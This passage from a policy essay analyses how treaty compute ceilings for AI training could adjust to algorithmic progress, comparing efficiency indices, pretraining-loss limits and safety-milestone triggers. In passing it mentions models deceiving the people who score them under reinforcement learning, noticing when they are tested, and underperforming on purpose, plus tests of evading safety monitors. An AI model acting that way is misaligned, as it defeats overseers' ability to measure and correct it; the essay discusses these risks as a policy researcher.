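Gundlach and colleagues think most of the gap between 100 and 22,000 comes from methods that save more compute in larger runs. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of 7.9 at an easy loss target to 29 at a harder one. They estimate that for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, an early transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7 at that scale, and everything else they tested multiplies it by 2.6. Their combined estimate is a gain of about 3,400 times, or a factor of 2.1 a year.

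This is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the runs were thousands of times smaller than those whose efficiency the experiments are supposed to explain. Ho and colleagues had found almost no scale dependence in their data on past models. But newer models tend to be larger, so it is hard to tell from such data whether efficiency improved with time or with size.

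If Gundlach and colleagues are right, no single value of g suits every ceiling. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 at 10²⁰. A ceiling of 10²⁵ should then fall to a quarter of its value, while one of 10²⁰ should fall by only about a tenth. Dividing the lower ceiling by 4 would cut the effective compute it permits to little more than a quarter of what it was before. A treaty with several limits, like MIRI's at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, might need a different rate for each.

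Small clusters would also take longer to become dangerous. At g = 1.6, the speedrun's rate for small models, a ceiling takes almost 15 years to fall from 10²⁵ to 10²² FLOP, compared with 6.3 years at g = 3.

The choice of reference method matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but shows no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because the method hasn't changed. A treaty that used the LSTM as its reference would therefore cut the ceiling by 39% a year, even without any new algorithms.

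Historical estimates come from a period when developers were scaling up very quickly. A ceiling would stop the largest runs from growing, which would end the part of measured progress that came from scaling up. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have favoured methods for large runs because compute was growing. Under a ceiling, they would have more reason to look for methods that help small runs. Past rates are therefore a poor guide to g under a treaty, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low.

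### How accurate an index would have to be

The table compares the main estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates and gives the most weight to the compute needed to run a model, which a training ceiling does not limit. Ho's figure in the last row is a personal best guess that includes reinforcement learning.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of g | Range |
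|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 | None given |
| Gundlach | Small models, 2019–2026 | 1.6, or 2.2 with data | None given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Least compute for equal scores, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57; overall view 20 | 2–200 |
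| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | Judgement after reviewing the literature | 10 | 2–50 |

Negotiators might prefer an official source, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, based on a 2024 study. Over two years, even this narrower range means dividing the ceiling by anywhere from 4 to 36.

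Agreement between sources can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three estimates of a factor of about 3 or 4 a year. One is for the compute needed to train models, one is Amodei's 2025 guess, and one is based on the falling price of running models.

If the treaty uses an estimate ĝ of the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and the true factor is g, the effective compute it permits will change by a factor of (g/ĝ)ᵗ after t years. To keep that change below a factor of two for five years, the parties would need to know g to within about 15%, and none of the estimates is nearly that precise.

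An agency could keep the error from compounding by measuring the total improvement since the treaty began, instead of applying an assumed rate every year. It would train one model at the original ceiling with the original recipe, and find the smallest training run that matches its performance with the best current recipe. If the current recipe needs a fifth of the compute, the ceiling would fall to a fifth of its starting level. A measurement that is off by a factor of 1.5 would put the ceiling off by the same factor, whether in the first year or the fifth.

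The tests would be expensive but affordable for a government. For a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, the original run would take about 3,300 H100s for 90 days, and the agency would have to do it only once. The tests would also measure efficiency at the ceiling's own scale, which would remove most of the uncertainty about how small runs compare with large ones. But the agency would still have to decide when two models match.

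### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most estimates of g describe pretraining, because companies publish very little about the compute they use for reinforcement learning. The gains these estimates leave out may be large. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it can't be used to measure these gains.

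Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Since they first appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that companies increased reinforcement learning and the compute used for answers within the same few months. Researchers therefore can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from better training.

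The same trained model can score very differently depending on how many tokens it may use during a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cyberattack exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it until given a budget of at least 30 million tokens. If an agency tested last year's model with a small budget and this year's with a large one, it would record a gain in training efficiency even if the two models were identical.

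Fixing the budget would make the comparison fair, but the parties would still have to choose its size. The index would miss methods that help models reason for longer if the budget were small, while a large budget would lower the training ceiling to offset compute that developers use after training. Lowering the ceiling for that reason could be justified if the parties care about what a model can ultimately do, but the index would no longer measure training efficiency.

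### Models that learn from other models

Distillation distorts an index of algorithmic progress as well as a compute ceiling. Ho's essay describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

At that ratio, distilling a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so an index that counts only the copy's own training shows a 33-fold gain in efficiency. If the index also counts the original model's training, as Aguirre's rule for ceilings does, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP and there is no gain.

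*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate, while Scher includes them because developers will use existing models to train new ones unless somebody stops them. Either choice can make sense, but the index has to treat distillation the same way the ceiling does. If the treaty counts the original model's compute toward a distilled model's total and the index does not, distillation counts against developers twice, by raising their compute count and by lowering the ceiling.

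One drawback of counting the original model's training compute is that a developer still needs only 3 × 10²³ FLOP to make a copy if anyone can download the original. Applying any of these rules also requires knowing which models are distilled, and companies often don't disclose this.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Researchers can calculate efficiency only for models whose training compute they know or can estimate, which excludes many of the strongest models. Scher, for example, left out OpenAI's o1 because he had no good estimate of its compute.

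Estimates of compute can also be badly wrong, as Anthropic's disclosure showed. If outsiders believe a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it took 10²⁶, they underestimate its developer's efficiency by a factor of three. That error equals a year of progress if efficiency triples annually (g = 3).

AI companies probably know much more. Davidson guesses that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and urges them to publish the data. They already have commercial reasons not to, and indexing the ceiling to algorithmic efficiency would add another, because evidence of faster progress would lower their ceiling. Some disclosure has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute, but not algorithmic efficiency.

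Secrecy matters most when the pace of progress is changing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%, because the company probably also gave its researchers more compute. An average of public progress over the past few years would not reveal such an acceleration until the resulting models came out.

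Outsiders might not recognise an acceleration in algorithmic progress. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and his colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. If each alarm triggered a cut, the compute ceiling would often fall when progress had not sped up.

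Existing law does none of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act allows updates to its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but has no formula for them.

An agency could still build a useful index from public methods. With agreed tests and an agreed scale, it could measure fairly reliably how much those methods had improved on average by some past date. The index would lag, but the parties could allow for a known delay. If g is about 3 and the index is a year behind, starting the ceiling at a third of the intended level would correct for the delay. The parties can't correct for a secret method this way, because only the developer knows how much compute it saves.

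## Limits set on model performance instead of compute

A developer with a secret, more efficient training method can train a stronger model than its rivals under a compute ceiling, but under a limit on model performance it would only reach the same limit with less compute. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a limit in November 2026. It would be based mainly on pretraining loss, and for pretraining it would work like a compute ceiling that adjusts automatically as algorithms become more efficient.

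### Why a fixed loss lowers the compute ceiling

In the scaling law that Ho and colleagues fitted to past models, loss depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training text. If a developer divides its compute between the two in the best proportion, both terms shrink together and the law simplifies to

loss = L₀ + k / (E × C)ᵞ

C is pretraining compute, E is algorithmic efficiency, and their product E × C is effective compute. As before, L₀ is the loss that no model can get below, and k is a constant. The exponent γ equals αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.15 when α and β are both near 0.3, a typical value. At that γ, ten times as much effective compute removes about 29% of the remaining gap between the loss and L₀.

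Now suppose a treaty prohibits any model whose loss is below some value M. Setting the loss equal to M and solving for effective compute gives

E × C = (k / (M − L₀))^(1/γ)

Everything on the right is constant, so the largest permitted run has the same effective compute every year. Calling that constant X,

C = X / E

which is the formula for an efficiency-indexed ceiling. The permitted compute falls faster when efficiency grows faster, and the parties never have to estimate g, because the text of the treaty stays the same.

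The formula assumes that a better method has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. But some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so any single estimate of g is unreliable. A loss limit also avoids this problem, because the developer has to stop at M whatever the shape of the loss curve.

Under a limit on performance, each developer also gets its own compute ceiling. If one company's methods are four times as efficient as another's, it reaches M with a quarter of the FLOP. An ordinary efficiency-indexed ceiling would allow both companies the same FLOP, so the more efficient one would end up with the better model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who similarly preferred a loss measure to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to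 come from compute efficiency.

### The OpenAI proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argued that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants companies to track how well their models predict and to use that measure in shared safety standards.

The measure is perplexity, or more conveniently its logarithm, which is the same thing as loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Averaging this over every token in a text gives the log-perplexity. A value of 0.9 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability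 of about 41%, and 0.7 means about 50%. (The typical value here is a geometric mean.)

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 (2022), measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that was kept out of the training data. He acknowledged that publishing the figures lets competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

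In the central paragraph, quoted in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects today's main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well by then, and models to notice more often that they are being tested.

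He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The proposal combines both kinds of moving ceiling. The permitted compute would fall as algorithms improved, and the limit itself would move when developers reached the milestone, provided someone could define one.

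Pachocki did not say that the first limit should lie between 0.68 and 0.70. Davidmanheim reports that several OpenAI employees soon stressed that the company was not making a specific proposal. But Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped that the field would agree to common limits.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Companies' figures are hard to compare, and the measure ignores progress outside pretraining. Loss is also not tied to tests that anyone could act on. A regulator cannot tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a bank. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

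A difficulty remains because nobody knows the floor, L₀ in the formula. Suppose γ is 0.15 and a developer wants to reduce loss from 0.9 to 0.7. This takes about 15 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 100 times as much if it is 0.5. A limit at 0.7 would hold effective compute constant in either case, but when the parties agreed to it, they would not know how much more effective compute it would take to reach it.

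### The sudden fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had a log-perplexity of about 0.876. Getting from there to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and less than 14 months at the new one.

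Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss on the chart. Loss began to improve with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and the internal model is better still.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, came a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, the company could run several larger training runs in quick succession on computing power it had not been using. On this account the fall is mostly a delayed catch-up, and gw thinks METR should have treated it as the default hypothesis.

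OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training FLOP, which would separate the two. An agency would need that second chart to index a compute ceiling to algorithmic efficiency, but a limit on loss would have stopped the same models with or without it.

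The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which it made with GPT-4o in 2024. The newer method uses fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so without a correction the curve would look too flat between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This change could not by itself explain a fall that started in 2026.

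Another criticism is that OpenAI tested its models on code. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they might predict it better without being more capable in general. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose parameters anyone can download. He measured their loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures correlated strongly, and his results barely depended on which one he used. This makes the use of code less worrying, although OpenAI's own models could differ.

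Patel and Han (2026) raise a more general problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They judged that loss on a fixed text could not fairly compare models trained on different data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. They combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 over the period, compared with 3.7 for better designs. If the same is true of large models, most progress comes from changes in the data, and those changes make losses hard to compare.

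### Stronger models at the same loss

On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic by publishing the loss curve of the Claude models. He welcomed the exchange of data but gave three reasons against basing a limit on loss.

Most importantly, loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) report the figures in the table. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

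| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Any loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

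Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but one with a higher loss may be just as capable. Loss therefore doesn't provide the upper bound on capability that a safety limit needs. If governments had set a limit just below GPT-4's loss in 2023, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 but probably allowed most of what OpenAI released until early 2026, including its first reasoning models.

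Outsiders can't fully check these scores. According to the reference entry *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's public ones. The examples also come from the period when companies were first scaling up reinforcement learning and its effect was probably most visible.

Ivanov's study gives a better estimate of the gap. He predicted the public Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their release dates and the losses of their underlying pretrained models. The 19 models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast,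 with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

If this carried over to the leading companies, a loss limit would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more people and chips into reinforcement learning, which could push the figure above 52%. The figure could instead fall below 52% if reinforcement learning gives diminishing returns on a pretrained model that no longer improves.

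Kaplan also objects to that shift of effort. He argues that a cap on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, possibly on smaller pretrained models, and that the result could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for deceiving whoever scores it, so a model that gets more of its ability from reinforcement learning could be harder to align than an equally capable model that learned mostly by predicting text. The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is harder to predict than its direction, because companies were already expanding reinforcement learning quickly without any limit on loss.

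### Different tokens and deliberate distortion

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer can change its loss figure through choices about training and the format of the test. Developers may make some of these choices without meaning to evade the limit, such as how to split text into tokens. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Since log-perplexity is an average per token, a model that splits the same text into more tokens gets a lower figure.

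Two models that predict a file of code equally well can have different log-perplexities if they divide it into different numbers of tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms of each model's probabilities add up to 900 for the whole file. A model that divides the file into 1,000 tokens then has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while one that divides it into 1,300 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Claude would look much closer to a naive limit than an equally good OpenAI model.

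A simple correction is to divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. If the file has 4,000 characters, both models score 0.225. Ivanov also made his figures independent of the token system. OpenAI employees told Davidmanheim's readers, in effect, that such an adjustment was not hard. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of test texts. Kaplan notes that, for now, each company measures loss on its own data with its own code, so only the shapes of the two published curves can be compared.

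Deliberate distortion is harder to rule out, because a performance limit rewards developers for making their models look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z and perplexity is calculated from the logarithms of token probabilities.

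Smaller distortions would also hide progress. If a developer changed its model to always put 10% of its probability on a meaningless extra token, the log-perplexity would rise by 0.105. That would hide about eight months of progress at the rate METR measured for 2026. The developer could later remove the extra token to restore the original model.

An auditor who could inspect the model would spot either trick. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and datasets, and possibly to train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure about cases where the developer has a legitimate reason for the change. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once or fill in missing words, or it might use data that makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. It would then be unclear whether the company had distorted the measure or just found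 a different way to train.

Small errors matter because loss changes slowly with compute. With γ at 0.15, a developer that overstates its distance from the floor by 10% can use almost twice the permitted effective compute. Even so, Davidmanheim thinks perplexity would be harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, and he may be right, since loss is at least a single number that an auditor can recompute on fresh text.

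### A useful but incomplete limit

Larsen and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. They analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would not train any model with a lower perplexity than today's for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI. Larsen also co-authored the rival proposal to limit the share of compute that companies spend on capabilities research.

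Their main doubt is about reinforcement learning. They find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They also want to restrict research into pretraining algorithms, since unused methods would otherwise accumulate, and they want an independent adjudicator, which Pachocki's post does not name.

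The unknown floor and the lack of a link to particular dangers make it hard to decide when to slow down, but this doesn't trouble the three, who think companies should slow down now in any case. Their answer holds only if one accepts their view of the risk. A government willing to stop only at a specific danger would still need to know which level of loss corresponds to it.

Another worry is that an incomplete limit could take the place of a better one. Larsen and colleagues think it more likely that a first working standard would make it easier to add more. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers limits on model capability a bad way to pace AI, and loss a poor measure of capability.

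On 30 November, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative. Four days later, Kaplan named three measures: a capability score taken after reinforcement learning, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index; direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors; and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. oaoage reports that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

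These measures cover more of the risks people fear than loss does. Tests of evasion bear directly on whether a company can control its model, and a measure of research speed would give warning of recursive self-improvement, which Kaplan says must not happen without human oversight. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that AI's share of the work of building new models and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

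However, limits on test scores have practical problems too, because models' scores on individual tests eventually approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorized the answer key can hardly score above 93%. A treaty limit based on such a test would soon fail to distinguish a slightly stronger model from a much stronger one.

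Combined indices such as Epoch's avoid this problem, but they need harder tests added over time, and each addition can shift the scores. A capability index also cannot easily prevent a model from underperforming, whether on its own initiative or because its developer trained it to. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, warned that AI capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role such rules give them.

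### Checking a limit before the model exists

A regulator can check a compute limit before training starts, because the developer's plan already shows how many operations the run will take.

Loss is the next easiest to predict. Developers train a series of small models with the recipe they intend to use, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the full run. *GPT 4.5* quotes members of the team that built that model, who called this predictability one of the defining features of the GPT series. The developer can also measure loss throughout the run and stop when it reaches the limit. Loss also needs to be measured late, because it usually drops further when developers make smaller adjustments to the model at the end of training. Otherwise, a company could pause just above the limit, finish training later, and call it post-training.

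The forecast depends on the developer's own small runs, which a regulator would have to see. A company that wanted a larger training run could submit results from a deliberately poor training recipe. The forecast would then show the full run staying safely within the limit, but the company would use its real recipe for that run and break the limit. The final measurement would expose this only after the model had been trained.

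Capability has traditionally been the hardest to forecast. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple challenge the view that only loss is predictable. They found that at a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, the logarithm of a model's accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in the training budget. An agency could use such a law to estimate a pretrained model's scores in advance. But the law's input is the pretraining budget, so it can't predict what reinforcement learning will add.

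| Limit on | Before training | During training | After training | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Known from the plan | Inspectors can count chips and hours | Records can confirm the total | Better algorithms, unless the ceiling falls |
| Pretraining loss | Developer can forecast it from small runs | Developer can stop at the limit | Auditors can measure it on fresh text | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
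| Capability tests | Rough forecast, for pretraining only | Auditors can test saved versions | Auditors can run the full tests | Untested abilities and deliberate underperformance |

A treaty could limit how low a model's loss may go and use that limit to set a compute ceiling for each training run. Suppose a company's small runs suggest that its new training recipe will reach the loss limit at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The agency would authorise that many operations, inspectors would count them, and auditors would measure the loss at the end. If the loss were lower than forecast, the company would have to stop using the model and would get a smaller compute allowance next time. The permitted compute would fall as methods improved, but inspectors would still know each run's ceiling before training began.

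Reinforcement learning would need a separate ceiling, like the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for post-training. This ceiling would also have to fall as methods improved, but the parties could not use pretraining loss to adjust it.

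## Ceilings that rise when safety milestones are met

A milestone-indexed ceiling rises when developers, researchers or inspectors demonstrate an advance that the treaty describes. It therefore lets developers build stronger models once somebody has worked out how to do so safely, which neither an efficiency-indexed ceiling nor a limit on loss does.

One formula can hold both rules. Let m(t) be a multiplier that starts at 1 and goes up each time somebody meets a milestone. With E(t) for algorithmic efficiency, as before, the ceiling is

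C(t) = C(0) × m(t) / E(t)

Suppose the ceiling starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, efficiency triples every year, and after two years researchers meet a milestone that raises m from 1 to 10. By then better algorithms have lowered the ceiling to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the milestone raises it to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The effective compute of the largest permitted run rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the treaty leaves out E(t), the milestones hardly matter. Under a fixed ceiling at g = 3, better algorithms give developers the same tenfold gain in about two years, even if they meet no milestones. A company that found the safety work expensive could wait instead. A milestone-indexed ceiling therefore also needs an efficiency index or a loss limit, and it will have the measurement problems of whichever one the parties choose.

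### Four kinds of milestone

A milestone can be a research result. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the example of Tegmark and Omohundro's programme to extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and attach proofs that they meet safety requirements. A treaty could raise the ceiling once researchers had done this for systems that deliver a good part of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. The proofs would remain valid, but they would cover only the systems and requirements in their premises.

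A safety milestone can be a measured property of a particular model. For example, the treaty might require that a model above some level of capability produce no harmful output while skilled attackers spend a fixed number of hours trying to elicit it. Inspectors can repeat this test, and they have to do so for each new model because the previous model's result may not hold.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer writes it, and reviewers accept or reject it. The developer may argue that the model is too weak to do serious damage, that safeguards would contain the model even if it tried, or that the model can be trusted not to try. Proofs and test results can serve as evidence, but someone still has to judge whether they are enough to support the argument.

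A working verification system lets each party confirm what the others' data centres are doing, which makes more complicated rules possible, but it doesn't show whether a model is safe. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains that governments could enforce a complete halt to large-scale AI research with declarations and physical inspections, but that to allow some training, they would need to see how the computers in data centres are being used. A treaty could therefore begin with a halt and permit training only once the monitoring equipment works.

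Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The successor would start as a research result, and each developer would then have to test whether it worked on their own models.

### What the treaty drafts ask for

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the strictest condition for raising the limit. The international agency that can lower the limit could also raise it if this is "deemed safe and advisable", which would require something at about the level of provable safety guarantees. Aguirre doesn't describe what the guarantees would have to cover.

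Aguirre relies on safety cases below his ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Before deploying a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, a developer must guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, and must include a kill switch that nobody can remove. Above the ceiling, the prohibition applies to everyone until the parties agree to lift the cap, whatever the safety case for an individual model. Finke observes that many people in AI development consider provably safe systems intractable, and if they are right, Aguirre's ceiling would in practice only ever fall.

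Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four conditions for lifting it: a years-long record of alignment researchers solving the problems they set out to solve, an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, including how many years of success would be enough and who would have to belong to the consensus.

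A proposed framework convention by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), contains a looser version. Development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold would stay prohibited until adequate safety and control mechanisms became available. When the prohibition would end depends almost entirely on what counts as "adequate".

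None of these clauses gives a value for m. A negotiator who doesn't know how much the ceiling would rise can't tell what the milestone is supposed to make safe.

### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

Finke's paper is the most thorough treatment of how such a limit should end. He assumes that China and the NATO states have agreed to a compute ceiling like MIRI's, and imagines it rising in steps. He calls the trigger for each step a "relaxation condition".

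He first looked for precedents in eight sets of agreements, among them the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None of them specifies what would count as achieving its purpose, which would allow its restrictions to end. Their terms for ending mainly cover how long the agreement lasts and how a state may leave early. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, ran for 15 years with an option to extend, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. A treaty whose restrictions loosen when scientists make progress would be new in arms control.

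Finke then graded seven types of condition on accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He gives the most weight to accuracy, which means that the condition tracks the real level of risk even when companies and governments try to manipulate it. Sovereignty comes next, and means that states keep a plausible way out if their own assessment changes. Verifiability means that everyone can tell when somebody has met the condition. He gives precedent the least weight.

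| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the treaty is permanent | Medium | Low | High |
| A fixed time has passed | Low | Medium | High |
| A state cites extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High |
| Safety research and society are prepared | High | Medium | Medium |
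| A later body sets the condition | Not graded | High | Not graded |

Only preparedness scores high on accuracy, and Finke doesn't think anyone can yet state it as a precise condition. An expert council could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the treaty, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more or less cautious. He considers giving the council a list of narrower questions, like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but does not settle on any.

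Finke instead recommends a treaty that runs for five years, during which the parties set up an organisation to propose the conditions for easing the treaty's restriction. The model for the treaty is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states that were unsure how to protect the ozone layer committed to research first. Unlike that convention, Finke's treaty would impose a restriction from the start and postpone only the conditions for easing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change.

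If the parties can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may agree to extend the treaty by two years, or terminate it. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice, in case a country outside the treaty was about to catch up. Four months is roughly how long the fastest data centre construction so far has taken.

Leaving the conditions until later is sensible, since researchers will know more in five years. But extending the treaty takes agreement, so a government that wanted the ceiling gone could reject every condition the new body proposed and then refuse the extension. The ceiling would end without anyone having shown that stronger models were safe. Finke wants to require the parties' consent because it protects them from conditions that are too strict as well as too lax, but under MIRI's rule the restrictions persist by default, which gives a reluctant party much more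 reason to negotiate.

Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the limit. If the parties never lowered it, algorithmic progress over the five years before the first condition took effect would increase the permitted effective compute 243-fold at g = 3 and almost 7,800-fold at g = 6.

### A treaty that pauses when audits go badly

By contrast, Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold, subject to audits of the models, the company's information security and its internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

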